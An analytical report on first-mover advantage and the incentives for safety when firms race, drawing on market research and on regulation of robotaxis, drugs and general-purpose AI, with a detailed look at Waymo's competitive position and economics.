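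Golder and Tellis suspected that even these estimates were too high. The databases had survivor bias because they left out firms that had failed. The databases also relied on one person at each firm to say when it had entered the market. In PIMS, 52 percent of businesses said yes when asked whether they had been "one of the pioneers".

Golder and Tellis instead searched books and periodicals, many of them written while the markets were new, to find out who had sold each product first. They examined 50 product categories, from chewing gum to video recorders, and based their main results on 36 of them. Old records were useful because people tend to forget firms that later declined. In the 1960s, for example, the magazine *Financial World* called Howard Johnson's, rather than McDonald's, the pioneer of restaurant franchising.

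They compared the first movers with early market leaders, meaning the firms that had the largest share when sales first began to grow quickly.

| | First movers | Early market leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Led the market at the time of the study | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the first movers, or five years after them in categories that began after the Second World War. First movers had a 10 percent share in this study, compared with about 30 percent in earlier ones. Survivor bias accounted for about half of the difference, since the first movers that survived had an average share of 19 percent. Golder and Tellis thought the rest probably came from misidentified first movers.

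These figures do not show that following is safer than going first. An early market leader is by definition a firm that has succeeded, so the comparison leaves out all the followers that failed. To learn which strategy is riskier, one would have to compare all first movers with all followers.

Other critics questioned the 47 percent failure rate. Golder and Tellis counted a firm as a failure when it stopped selling the product under its original brand name. One critic, Rooney, told the Los Angeles Times (1996) that the rate was too high because many start-ups disappear when their owners sell them at a profit.

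Lieberman and Montgomery objected to how Golder and Tellis defined products. Golder and Tellis classed Xerox as a follower in copying machines because 3M had introduced its Thermofax copier nine years earlier. Lieberman and Montgomery replied that the Thermofax needed coated paper and that Xerox sold the first plain-paper copier. Golder and Tellis had anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that if researchers may define products as narrowly as they like, they can call the leader of any market its pioneer, and no evidence could count against first-mover advantage. Even careful researchers can misidentify a pioneer. Lieberman and Montgomery describe Amazon as the pioneer of internet retailing, but Charles Stack was selling books online in 1992, two years before Jeff Bezos founded Amazon.

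Golder and Tellis's records also suggest that a firm can lead a market for decades without having been first. In 1983 the trade magazine *Advertising Age* reported that 19 of the 25 brands that led their markets in 1923 still did. Many people took this as evidence of first-mover advantage, but Gillette entered the safety razor market 27 years after the first mover, and Wrigley entered the chewing gum market 21 years after. The first mover became the long-lived leader in only four of the 50 categories, and only Crisco, a vegetable shortening, clearly owed its position to being first.

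This finding changes the argument about racing but does not refute it. In some winner-take-most markets, the winner may be the first firm to spend heavily on reaching a mass market. AI developers who believe this would still have a reason to hurry, but they would focus on reaching a large scale first and worry less about a rival launching earlier.

### What happened to their profits

Researchers are much more likely to find a first-mover advantage when they measure success by market share. Lieberman and Montgomery describe an analysis by Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon, who examined 90 statistical tests from 22 studies. They recorded whether each test used market share as its measure, covered an industry the researchers had selected, ignored differences in the firms' capabilities, or left out firms that had failed. A test with all four features had a 99 percent chance of finding that first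 movers did better, compared with 8 percent for a test with none of them.

VanderWerf and Mahon found that leaving out failed firms had no significant effect on whether a study found any first-mover advantage. This seems to contradict Golder and Tellis, but both can be right because Golder and Tellis measured how large the advantage was.

Market leaders do not always make good profits. The RCA brand was first in colour television and still had the largest share decades later, but General Electric sold the business because it was not profitable enough, as Golder and Tellis noted.

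William Boulding and Markus Christen (2003) studied profit directly in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?* and found that businesses that were first to market were less profitable than followers in the long run, for both consumer and industrial goods. The first movers had the usual advantage with customers, but their higher costs outweighed it. They were more profitable for about the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that.

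A firm could know all this and still sensibly choose to go first. Suppose a first mover earns 10 a year more than a follower for 13 years, and 10 a year less in every year after that. To an investor who requires a return of 10 percent a year, the early gains are worth about 71 today and the later losses about 29, so going first is clearly better. If the investor requires only 5 percent, the gains are worth about 94 and the losses about 106, so following is slightly better. Investors in risky new technologies usually want high returns, so they would give little weight to a disadvantage that begins in the second decade.

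Boulding and Christen used the PIMS data, so their "first movers" are businesses that described themselves as pioneers and survived long enough to report their results. The true first movers, including those that failed, may have done worse. Boulding and Christen's later paper, *Pioneering Plus a Broad Product Line Strategy* (2009), examined firms that fill a market with versions of their product before rivals arrive. Earlier research suggested that this builds market share, but whether it also raises profit depends on how it affects the firm's costs.

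Evidence from companies entering China is mixed. Lieberman and Montgomery report that a study of 4,480 firms by Cui and Lui found a small first-mover advantage in market share but little in profit. Luo and Peng studied 96 foreign-owned or partly foreign-owned businesses and found that earlier entrants earned better returns on sales and equity, but that in their first three years their return on investment was only a little over half that of late entrants. This is the reverse of the pattern Boulding and Christen found, in which first movers did well at the start and badly later. The Chinese studies also concern firms entering a new country, often with products they already sold elsewhere, which is less risky than launching an entirely new product.

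Nearly all this research compares first movers with followers, but a firm deciding when to launch needs to know what it would earn by waiting. Suppose a start-up earns 2 by going first and a large company then earns 10 by following. If the start-up would have earned nothing by waiting, it was right to go first, even though the follower earned much more. Kubilay Cirik and Richard Makadok proposed in 2023 that researchers should estimate how a first mover would have fared if it had waited, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The same comparison determines whether firms race in the models of Choi and colleagues and others. It is difficult to make for real firms because nobody can observe what a firm would have earned from the choice it rejected.

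Lieberman gave up on studying the internet companies of the 1990s because he could not decide which of them counted as first movers or how to measure their advantage. "On balance, first-movers don't do well," he told UCLA Anderson Review in 2026, although he accepts that being first is sometimes better.

### Conditions under which a first mover keeps the market

Researchers broadly agree on the conditions that decide whether being first is an advantage. A first mover that meets one of the conditions below can still lose, but meeting several improves its chances. Boulding and Christen found that patent protection, a strong market position and a lack of learning by consumers could together make a first mover's profit advantage last. Most of the other evidence in the list comes from Lieberman and Montgomery's 2012 survey.

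1. The product is hard to copy. Rivals would need many years to match it, or would have to spend nearly as much as the first mover did. If the protection comes from a patent, the first mover's prices and profits would fall when the patent expires.

2. Making or using the product teaches the first mover things that rivals cannot buy. Its costs would fall, or its product would become safer, as it gained experience. A well-funded newcomer would need similar experience to catch up. Lieberman found in 1989 that this condition failed in 39 chemical industries. Experience reduced costs considerably, but the knowledge spread, and followers were able to enter late.

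3. The first mover takes scarce inputs or permits early. Rivals with working products would be unable to sell them, or would pay much more than the first mover did for sites, materials or licences. A city that issued a fixed number of robotaxi permits and gave them all to the first applicant would create this condition. A city that licensed every company able to pass the same tests would not.

4. Switching is costly, or users attract more users. Customers would stay with the first mover even if a rival offered an equally good product for less, and few would use both. Network effects can also hurt a first mover. In a study of 45 office products and consumer durables, Srinivasan and colleagues found that first movers generally survived for a shorter time where network effects were stronger. The effect could be positive for large firms and for radically new products.

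5. The lead time is long. First movers would have larger shares in markets where the second firm arrived later, as Huff and Robinson found in 1994. Long leads have become rarer. Agarwal and Gort studied 46 major innovations and found that the average wait for a competitor fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years in the period from 1967 to 1986.

6. The first mover holds the complementary assets. It would keep most of what customers pay, without giving a large part to a partner, and a follower with bigger factories or a larger sales force would not quickly overtake it. The assets must also be ready in time. Adner and Kapoor found that companies that were first to sell a new generation of chip-printing tools did badly if other firms had not yet solved the technical problems in the masks and light-sensitive coatings that chipmakers use with the tools.

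7. The technology changes slowly. The same firm would lead for many years with much the same product. If the technology changed quickly, the first mover's advantage would tend to disappear with each new generation, as it did in European mobile telephony. Samsung kept its lead in memory chips through several generations, but it had to be first again each time.

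## The view that competition can reward caution

A first mover with patents, permits and loyal customers can still lose its market after one bad accident. Firms that know this may compete on safety as well as speed. According to Askell and colleagues, economists who study product safety generally agree that markets encourage firms to make safer products, because well-informed customers avoid dangerous ones or pay less for them. Rivals can strengthen this incentive by giving customers who distrust one firm an alternative. Askell and colleagues think a first mover able to keep out every later rival would probably have less reason to invest in safety, though it would still have some.

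In the two-firm robotaxi example, an accident cost the firm 60, and launching early was profitable only if the firm expected more than 56 percent of the profit. If an accident costs 250 instead and the profit at stake stays the same, a 10 percent chance of one costs 25 on average, and the threshold rises to 75 percent. A firm that expects a 70 percent share now waits, because launching alone would earn it 45 and finishing the tests earns 50.

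A loss of 250 is two and a half times the entire profit from that city, so losing the permit there could account for only part of it. The rest would have to come from damages, or from customers and permits lost in other cities.

### How approval, liability and reputation work

A drug company earns nothing from a drug until a regulator approves it, and the regulator can refuse or ask for another trial. A company that cuts corners may therefore lose the lead it was trying to gain. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) notes that vaccine makers are in the same position. AI developers, by contrast, can usually release their product without such approval.

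Suppose the two firms in the example need a regulator's approval, an accident again costs 60, and a firm whose hasty application fails comes second. The hasty firm earns 64 if it is approved, after subtracting the average cost of an accident, and 30 if it is refused. It would earn 50 if both firms finished their tests. Rushing is therefore more profitable only if the regulator approves more than about 59 percent of hasty applications, so a regulator can stop the race without refusing all of them.

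Regulators can also withdraw permission after granting it. In October 2021 one of Pony.ai's test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the California DMV quickly withdrew the company's permit. Tiny rounding errors had made the driving system shut down less than three seconds before the crash. Pony.ai corrected the code at once, and the federal recall covered only three cars. But the company did not get its permit back until late 2022, and could then test only with a safety driver on board, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

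Liability law makes a firm pay for harm it causes, including external harm. If courts made a firm in the example pay for the 400 of damage that each accident did to other people, on top of its own loss of 60, skipping the tests would cost it 46 on average. It would then launch early only if it expected more than 96 percent of the profit. Each firm would work out how much testing was enough from what it might have to pay, so the courts would not need to know this in advance.

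Reputation matters because customers and city governments can leave a firm for a more careful rival after an accident. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that patients and doctors strongly prefer medicines with a proven safety record. But the penalty varies between firms. Askell and colleagues cite research by Rhee and Haunschild, who found that American carmakers with good reputations lost more in the market after serious recalls than those with poor ones. An unknown start-up may have little reputation to lose.

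The main evidence that these incentives can work comes from the drug industry. Drug companies are also in a hurry, but they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and the market together make companies bear the cost of unsafe drugs. They do not test this explanation, and they allow that something else may be preventing such a race. Grey and Segerie give the same explanation, but they take it from Askell and colleagues, so they do not add independent support.

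### What the incentives need

People cannot punish a firm for harm they cannot see or trace to its product. Suppose a drug raises the share of patients who have a heart attack from 2 percent to 3 percent. If 100,000 patients take it, the drug causes 1,000 of their 3,000 heart attacks, but doctors cannot tell which ones. A court could reject every claim if it requires each patient to show that the drug was more likely than not the cause. A clinical trial can detect the increase by comparing patients who take the drug with those who do not, which is one reason to require trials before sale rather than rely on lawsuits afterwards.

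Robotaxi accidents are easier to trace because the cars record what happened. Regulators still have to obtain the recordings, however, and California revoked Cruise's permit in 2023 amid claims that the company had shown officials only part of a crash video. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the California DMV often learned only from social media and news reports that driverless cars had stalled in traffic. The DMV's new rules require every permit holder to report crashes, stalled cars and system failures. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

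Tesla's San Francisco Bay Area service, which uses safety drivers, operates under the kind of permit that a limousine company holds. Electrek (2026) noted that this permit does not require the safety reports that Waymo and Zoox must file with the California Public Utilities Commission, so passengers cannot use those reports to compare Tesla with its rivals.

Customers may not be able to tell which company is safest even from complete reports. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over that distance. Deaths are too rare to rank robotaxi companies by, so customers have to judge from minor crashes, which may be a poor guide to serious ones.

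Some AI systems put people other than the customer at risk. Courts buy software that estimates whether an accused person will reoffend, but its errors mostly hurt the accused. Askell and colleagues also discuss facial recognition, which governments could use to suppress political speech. Safeguards may cost a developer more than they earn if it is not liable for such misuse. Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition, including rules that would make developers invest in reducing its risks.

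### Weaknesses of approval

Requiring approval removes the reward for selling an untested drug, but a company still gains by finishing its tests first. Some approval routes increase that gain. The FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and the company must then confirm that patients do better. The first company to show such a sign can start selling while others wait to learn whether their patients live longer.

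Companies also value a faster review. An FDA priority review voucher shortens the target review time from ten months to six. Companies may sell these vouchers to each other, and buyers have typically paid about $100 million or more for one. Part of that price reflects the value of earlier sales, which a company would want even without rivals.

The FDA aims to review drugs with a newer voucher much faster, in one to two months, under the same legal standards for safety and effectiveness as any other drug, according to its *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*. The voucher therefore shortens the review but not the trials. For example, a Johnson & Johnson drug combination for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, received a voucher in December 2025 and approval the following March. The combination had cut the risk of death by 54 percent in a phase 3 trial, according to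 BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* (2026). Nothing in that record suggests the company skimped on evidence, though a shorter review gives reviewers less time to find mistakes.

The vouchers could also put one company ahead of another for reasons unrelated to safety. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said in a November 2025 agency announcement that the vouchers went to companies that had agreed to lower prices, make drugs in the United States or address an unmet health need. The advocacy group CSPI (2026) reported that 10 of the 22 drugs with vouchers belonged to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House.

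The program may now be over. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported on November 12 that the FDA had quietly shelved it. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, reported that the agency has awarded no new vouchers since Makary left in May, but that the federal health department says the pilot is continuing. Liu also reported that the FDA appeared to have paused publication of its complete response letters, which tell companies why it will not approve their drugs as submitted. Without these letters, doctors and investors will find it harder to tell which companies sent in weak evidence.

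A large company can quickly meet the mileage requirement in California's approval process for robotaxis. The DMV requires 50,000 miles for a whole phase of testing, and Waymo's cars in the state averaged about 61,000 miles a day from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. A company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). How much the process rewards caution depends mainly on how closely officials examine the safety case.

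The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would let companies earn money from passengers or freight while they are still testing, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026). The transportation secretary could limit the number of vehicles and the revenue. Even with those limits, a company could start profiting before it had finished showing that its product was safe. The bill would also stop states from banning automated driving systems.

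A harsh penalty may deter firms less than a mild one if the regulator hesitates to use it. In the robotaxi example, suppose that losing all its permits would cost a firm 250, but the regulator revokes them after only one accident in five. The average penalty for launching early is then 5. If the regulator instead imposed a restriction costing 100 after every accident, the average penalty would be 10. Until April 2026, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it seldom did. It can now reduce a company's fleet, hours or area instead. In November, it barred Waymo from freeways but let the company keep operating on city streets.

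### Weaknesses of liability and reputation

Courts cannot collect more than a firm and its insurers have. In the example where an accident costs 460 in total, a firm with only 150 in assets would lose 150, and the victims would bear the rest. Its average cost of launching early would be 15 and its threshold 65 percent, so a firm expecting a 70 percent share would race again. Askell and colleagues warn that companies may give too little weight to catastrophes for this reason.

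Purdue Pharma, the maker of the approved opioid painkiller OxyContin, learned from clinical trials that the drug was addictive but kept marketing it aggressively, according to Grey and Segerie. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2019 while facing thousands of lawsuits. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer can charge a reckless firm more before anyone is hurt. But some harms could be too large for any insurer to cover, and others, such as a general loss of trust in online information, are not caused by any single company.

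Reputation can also fail to reward caution because the public may blame a whole industry for one firm's accident. Suppose that each robotaxi accident still costs the industry 60, but the two firms lose 30 each, whichever of them caused it. A firm's own accidents now cost it half as much, and the threshold for launching early falls from 56 to 53 percent. The careful firm also loses 30 whenever its rival has an accident. After public safety officials in San Francisco complained about driverless cars, California's legislature passed a law in 2024 that imposed new duties on every company operating them, whatever its record.

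City governments often lack the power to bar a company from operating. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to reject Waymo's request to run a commercial service throughout the city. The Authority cited emergency calls about cars that had driven erratically or blocked streets, sometimes for hours. The CPUC approved the service that August anyway.

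### The rules in late 2026

A robotaxi company in California may need new approval from the DMV or the CPUC when it changes its cars or its service. In August 2026, a CPUC manager ruled on Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and its new Ojai car (Huneycutt, 2026). Electrek reported that the decision cleared Waymo to charge for driverless rides in 18 counties.

The federal government does not approve robotaxis before sale. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and in July 2026 officials were still developing requirements for how driverless cars should behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

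If a robotaxi injures someone, the courts decide who pays. California requires the manufacturer to show that it can cover $5 million in damages. A federal bill on driverless trucks would make the manufacturer responsible for the driving task but leave liability to the courts (FreightWaves, *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*). A House committee approved the bill 62 to 2 in May (Mondaq, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026).

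An AI-designed drug needs the same FDA approval as any other, because the law regulates the drug, not how it was found. The company can still be sued after approval. The Supreme Court ruled in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that a patient could sue a drugmaker for inadequate warnings even though the FDA had approved the label.

Developers of general-purpose AI models face much weaker rules. Grey and Segerie wrote in September 2025 that approval processes were minimal or nonexistent for most uses of AI, that liability law was underdeveloped, and that customers struggled to judge safety. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The European Union's AI Act places similar duties on makers of the most capable models. Neither law requires developers to get a regulator's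 approval before release. SB 53's strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than such a company's average daily revenue.

| Product | Who must approve it before sale | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis in California | The DMV approves the driverless cars, and the CPUC approves the paid service | The company, if a court finds it liable |
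| AI-designed drugs in the United States | The FDA approves each drug for a particular use | The manufacturer, if patients can prove that the drug or its warnings were defective and harmed them |
| General-purpose AI models in the United States | Nobody | Often unclear, because the developer, the user and any company that built on the model may all have contributed |

The same software can fall under very different rules depending on its use. A developer can sell a general-purpose model that proposes new molecules as soon as the model is ready, but a molecule it proposes must go through years of trials. The trials protect patients from a bad drug but do not check whether the model could help someone design a poison.

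## Who profits from being first in autonomous driving

Waymo was the first company to sell driverless rides and is now the largest robotaxi company in the United States. Its position is only limited evidence that the first mover wins, because Waymo was not first in every city, Alphabet has never reported a profit from it, and rivals are still entering the market.

### Who entered and who left

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009 and became a separate company in 2016, was the first to sell rides with nobody at the wheel. It began charging passengers in the suburbs of Phoenix in December 2018, at first with an employee behind the wheel, and opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020. Other companies had carried passengers sooner. The start-up nuTonomy gave free rides in Singapore in August 2016, and Uber began giving rides in Pittsburgh a few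 weeks later, both with safety drivers.

Several well-funded competitors gave up. Uber sold its self-driving programme to the start-up Aurora in December 2020. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen financed, closed in October 2022. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

Cruise was the first mover in San Francisco. It won permission to charge for driverless rides in June 2022, 14 months before Waymo did, but lost its permit in October 2023. Waymo now has its largest fleet in the San Francisco area.

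Baidu's Apollo Go began charging for driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. Two other Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, also sell driverless rides. Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas that September.

### The operators in late 2026

Waymo was serving 14 cities on September 2, 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026), and added a fifteenth later that month (Jayaprakash, *Alphabet's Waymo secures $5 billion term loan to accelerate expansion*). By early October, it had more than 4,000 driverless cars in service, including 1,154 authorised in Texas (Formosa Deportiva, *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin*, 2026).

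Tesla is much smaller but growing fast. Texas had authorised 45 of its Cybercabs, two-seat cars without steering wheels, when Tesla launched them in Austin on September 3. By late October the state had authorised 449, plus 362 driverless Model Ys, according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026). Tesla operates in six American metropolitan areas, often in only a small part of each and mostly at low speeds (Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026)).

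The figures for the Chinese companies below come from their own announcements and are about a year older.

| Operator | Where it runs | Cars | Rides | Person at the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 15 American metropolitan areas | More than 4,000 | More than 500,000 paid rides a week | No |
| Tesla | Six American metropolitan areas | 811 with driverless authorisation in Texas | Nearly 2 million driverless miles in total | In the Bay Area, but not in its driverless Texas fleet |
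| Zoox | Parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco | A small fleet | Free | No |
| Apollo Go | 22 cities, mostly in China (October 2025) | More than 1,000 (May 2025) | Up to 250,000 a week (October 2025) | No |
| Pony.ai | Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen | 961 (November 2025) | About 23 a day for each of its newest cars in Guangzhou | No |
| WeRide | Abu Dhabi and several Chinese cities | Nearly 750 (autumn 2025) | No comparable figure | Depends on the city |

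Prices vary even more than fleet sizes. The price-comparison company Obi found in spring 2025 that a Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about $20 on average, compared with $14 to $16 for similar Lyft and Uber trips. Passengers were evidently willing to pay extra for a driverless car when only one company offered one. In Guangzhou, by contrast, Pony.ai's newest cars each took in about 299 yuan a day, or less than $2 a ride.

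### Waymo's growth and its target

Waymo passed 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 100,000 that August and 200,000 in February 2025. It announced more than 400,000 a year later, in *Accelerating our global growth* (2026), and 500,000 in March 2026. The first three doublings took three months, six months and about a year. Weekly rides therefore grew by a fairly constant amount, about 17,000 each month, and percentage growth slowed until the jump in March.

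Waymo aims to provide one million rides a week by the end of 2026, but in October it still gave its total as more than 500,000, TechCentral.ie reported. Unless the true number was well above that, the company had little more than two months to double it.

With 4,000 cars and 500,000 rides a week, Waymo provides 125 weekly rides per car, or about 18 a day. At that rate, one million weekly rides would take 8,000 cars. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027. The ride target is consistent with the 8,000-car target, but Waymo has to find passengers for the extra cars as well as build them.

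Waymo may have difficulty finding those passengers in California. Hubbard calculated from state data that Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week there in September, only 8 percent more than at its previous peak in April. If the national total was close to 500,000, the other states accounted for about 143,000. They would have to reach 643,000 for Waymo to meet its target without further growth in California.

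### Revenue, losses and the valuation

Alphabet does not publish Waymo's revenue separately, but two people told Bloomberg in late 2025 that it was running at more than $350 million a year, according to Patria.cz's *Waymo chce od investorů získat 15 miliard dolarů*. Two months later, investors valued Waymo at $126 billion, about 360 times that revenue, up from just over $45 billion in October 2024.

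The losses are also growing. Other Bets, the Alphabet division that contains Waymo, lost $1.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $1.24 billion a year earlier (DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ yatırımları meyve verdi* (2026)), and $2.05 billion in the third quarter. Its revenue grew only 8 percent over the year to that third quarter (Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026)), while Waymo's rides in California grew by about half. The division also sells internet connections, so its total revenue is a poor measure of Waymo's fares. At $17 a ride, 500,000 rides a week would bring in about $110 million a quarter, less than a third of the division's $372 million in revenue.

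Since losses are normal during an expansion, what matters more is whether one car earns more than it costs to run.

### What one car might earn

Nobody outside Waymo knows what its cars cost to run, so the costs in this example are invented. The car provides 125 rides a week at $17 each. That fare is roughly what the $350 million estimate implies if Waymo was then providing 400,000 rides a week. The car's 53,000 miles a year are based on Waymo's California cars, which drove about eight miles per ride in the third quarter, including miles without a passenger.

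| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Fares: 6,500 rides at $17 | $110,500 |
| Car and sensors: $120,000 spread over five years | −$24,000 |
| Electricity, tyres and repairs: 25 cents a mile | −$13,250 |
| Cleaning, charging and parking: $50 a day | −$18,250 |
| Remote help and customer service: $20 a day | −$7,300 |
| Insurance | −$8,000 |
| Profit before central costs | $39,700 |

Central costs, such as software development, do not rise with each new car. If they come to $4 billion a year, Waymo needs about 100,000 such cars to break even, 25 times its present fleet. Investors who want a 10 percent annual return would need $12.6 billion in annual profit to justify a value of $126 billion, if that profit never grew. Waymo would then need about 418,000 cars, roughly 100 times its present fleet.

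The result depends heavily on the fare. If a rival forces the fare down from $17 to $12, the profit per car falls from $39,700 to $7,200, and Waymo needs more than 550,000 cars to break even. Below about $10.90, every car loses money. Waymo could keep four-fifths of the rides in a city and still lose nearly all its profit there, because the rival needs only enough cars to make passengers compare prices in order to force the fare down.

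Chinese companies offer some evidence that a robotaxi can pay for itself. Patria.cz described Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, as already profitable, but Baidu itself claimed only that its cars in Wuhan covered their costs. In November 2025, Pony.ai made a similar claim about its newest cars in Guangzhou, though the company as a whole lost about $62 million in the quarter it was reporting on.

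### Driving data

Several of the conditions that let a first mover keep its market could apply to Waymo. Its investors most often mention experience that rivals cannot buy. Konstantine Buhler of Sequoia, which helped lead the February funding round, credited Waymo with a "compounding data advantage". Jared Middleman of Dragoneer, another lead investor, said he believed its technical lead would endure. Both have a financial interest in persuading others, because they hold shares in Waymo.

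The reasoning is that a system soon learns little from ordinary driving, so a company needs enormous mileage to encounter rare situations. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. If a hazard occurs once in 10 million miles, Waymo's cars would have encountered it about 27 times, while Tesla's, with nearly 2 million driverless miles, probably would not have encountered it.

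Tesla, however, also gets data from the about 1.74 million customers who subscribe to its driver-assistance system, which they must supervise. Their cars meet rare hazards too, though when a human takes over, Tesla can't see what the software would have done next. Companies can also create hazards in simulation. Tesla, Apollo Go and Pony.ai all removed the driver without access to Waymo's records, so a rival can enter the market with far fewer than 270 million driverless miles. It may need many more driverless miles than Tesla has to drive everywhere Waymo does. But even with its experience, Waymo had trouble with construction zones on freeways.

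### Permits and depots

Permits protect a first mover when regulators issue only a few. Neither California nor Texas limits how many companies can get them, and Tesla increased its authorised Cybercab fleet in Texas tenfold in about seven weeks. California's slower process gives Waymo more protection, but part of that protection results from Tesla's own choice. Clubic reported that Tesla keeps safety drivers in its Bay Area cars because it does not want to share its data with the state.

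Regulatory approval may matter more as the technology improves. ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026) reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's self-driving work, expects regulation to become the main obstacle to expansion in the first half of 2027, replacing technology. Tesla has an incentive to tell shareholders that its technical problems are nearly over, and it has missed such deadlines before. In July 2025 Elon Musk, its chief executive, promised that customers in some areas would have cars that drove unsupervised by the end of that year, a date Tesla has since moved to the second quarter of 2027.

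Local officials could also turn against the company already operating in their city. Some in San Diego objected to Waymo's arrival and asked the state for more control over where and when robotaxis run (Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026)). Permits are most likely to be scarce at airports, which control their own kerbs. Waymo can collect passengers at the Las Vegas and San Antonio airports but was still negotiating with Los Angeles International in November.

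Robotaxis also need somewhere to be charged and cleaned overnight. A company that takes the best sites early, with enough electrical capacity for hundreds of cars, could make its rivals drive farther or pay more. Waymo's use of public chargers in San Diego County, which has annoyed other drivers, suggests that private sites are not always ready in time. But a newcomer can hire a depot operator. Sriram reported in *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* that Lyft opened an 80,000-square-foot depot in Nashville in October and charges a fee for each Waymo car it has ready for service. Lyft could sell the same service to Waymo's competitors.

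### Fleet density

A company with more cars in a neighbourhood can usually send one sooner. Shorter waits attract more passengers, who justify more cars. This is a network effect, but a limited one. If free cars are scattered at random with *d* of them per square mile, the nearest is on average

1 ÷ (2√*d*) miles away in a straight line.

With one free car per square mile, the nearest is half a mile away and, at 15 miles an hour, arrives in two minutes. The wait falls to one minute with four cars per square mile and to 30 seconds with 16. Because each halving of the wait requires four times as many cars, the leader gains less and less from adding them. If the leader has 16 free cars per square mile, a rival with a quarter as many would keep passengers waiting only 30 seconds longer.

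The advantage of being first is also local. Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet in each city, published in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), imply about 3.6 cars per square mile in the San Francisco area, 1.4 in Phoenix and fewer than one in Orlando. A rival that served only 30 square miles could match the San Francisco density with about 110 cars. Tesla's small service areas make sense for this reason as well as for technical ones. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's cars drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week in October, though Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles as Tesla nationally.

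A larger fleet does not necessarily carry more passengers per car. Waymo's miles in California rose by 18 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026 while its rides fell by 3 percent, and the share of miles without a passenger rose from 41 to 48 percent. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that the summer's freeway pause may have left them badly distributed. The first explanation would be the worst for Waymo because it would mean the company had already passed the point where greater density helps.

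### Vehicle cost

Cheap cars favour a follower that owns factories. Tesla is offering the Cybercab to selected customers for $29,990 plus a compulsory subscription of $299 a month, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Tesla may be selling the car for less than it costs to make. But in the example above, a rival whose cars cost $30,000 each instead of $120,000 would save $18,000 a year per car, or about $2.80 a ride. It could charge $14 a ride and earn almost as much per car as Waymo does at $17.

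The saving matters only if the cheaper car can do the job. The Cybercab has no lidar and seats only two, and early passengers complained of long waits and cars that stopped in the wrong place. Waymo is also trying to cut its costs by buying from several carmakers. Stumpf reported that Hyundai has said it plans to build tens of thousands of cars for Waymo. Large orders should lower the price, but Hyundai can also build for Waymo's rivals, so being first gives Waymo little lasting advantage in vehicles.

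### Ride-hailing apps

Uber's app is the complementary asset that matters most in this industry, because millions of people already use it to get a ride. In Austin and Atlanta, passengers can hail Waymo's cars only through Uber. Waymo plans to start offering rides there through its own app in January 2028, while hundreds of its cars stay on Uber's until at least May of that year (Infobae's *Waymo explica por qué dejará de usar autos de Uber en 2028* (2026)).

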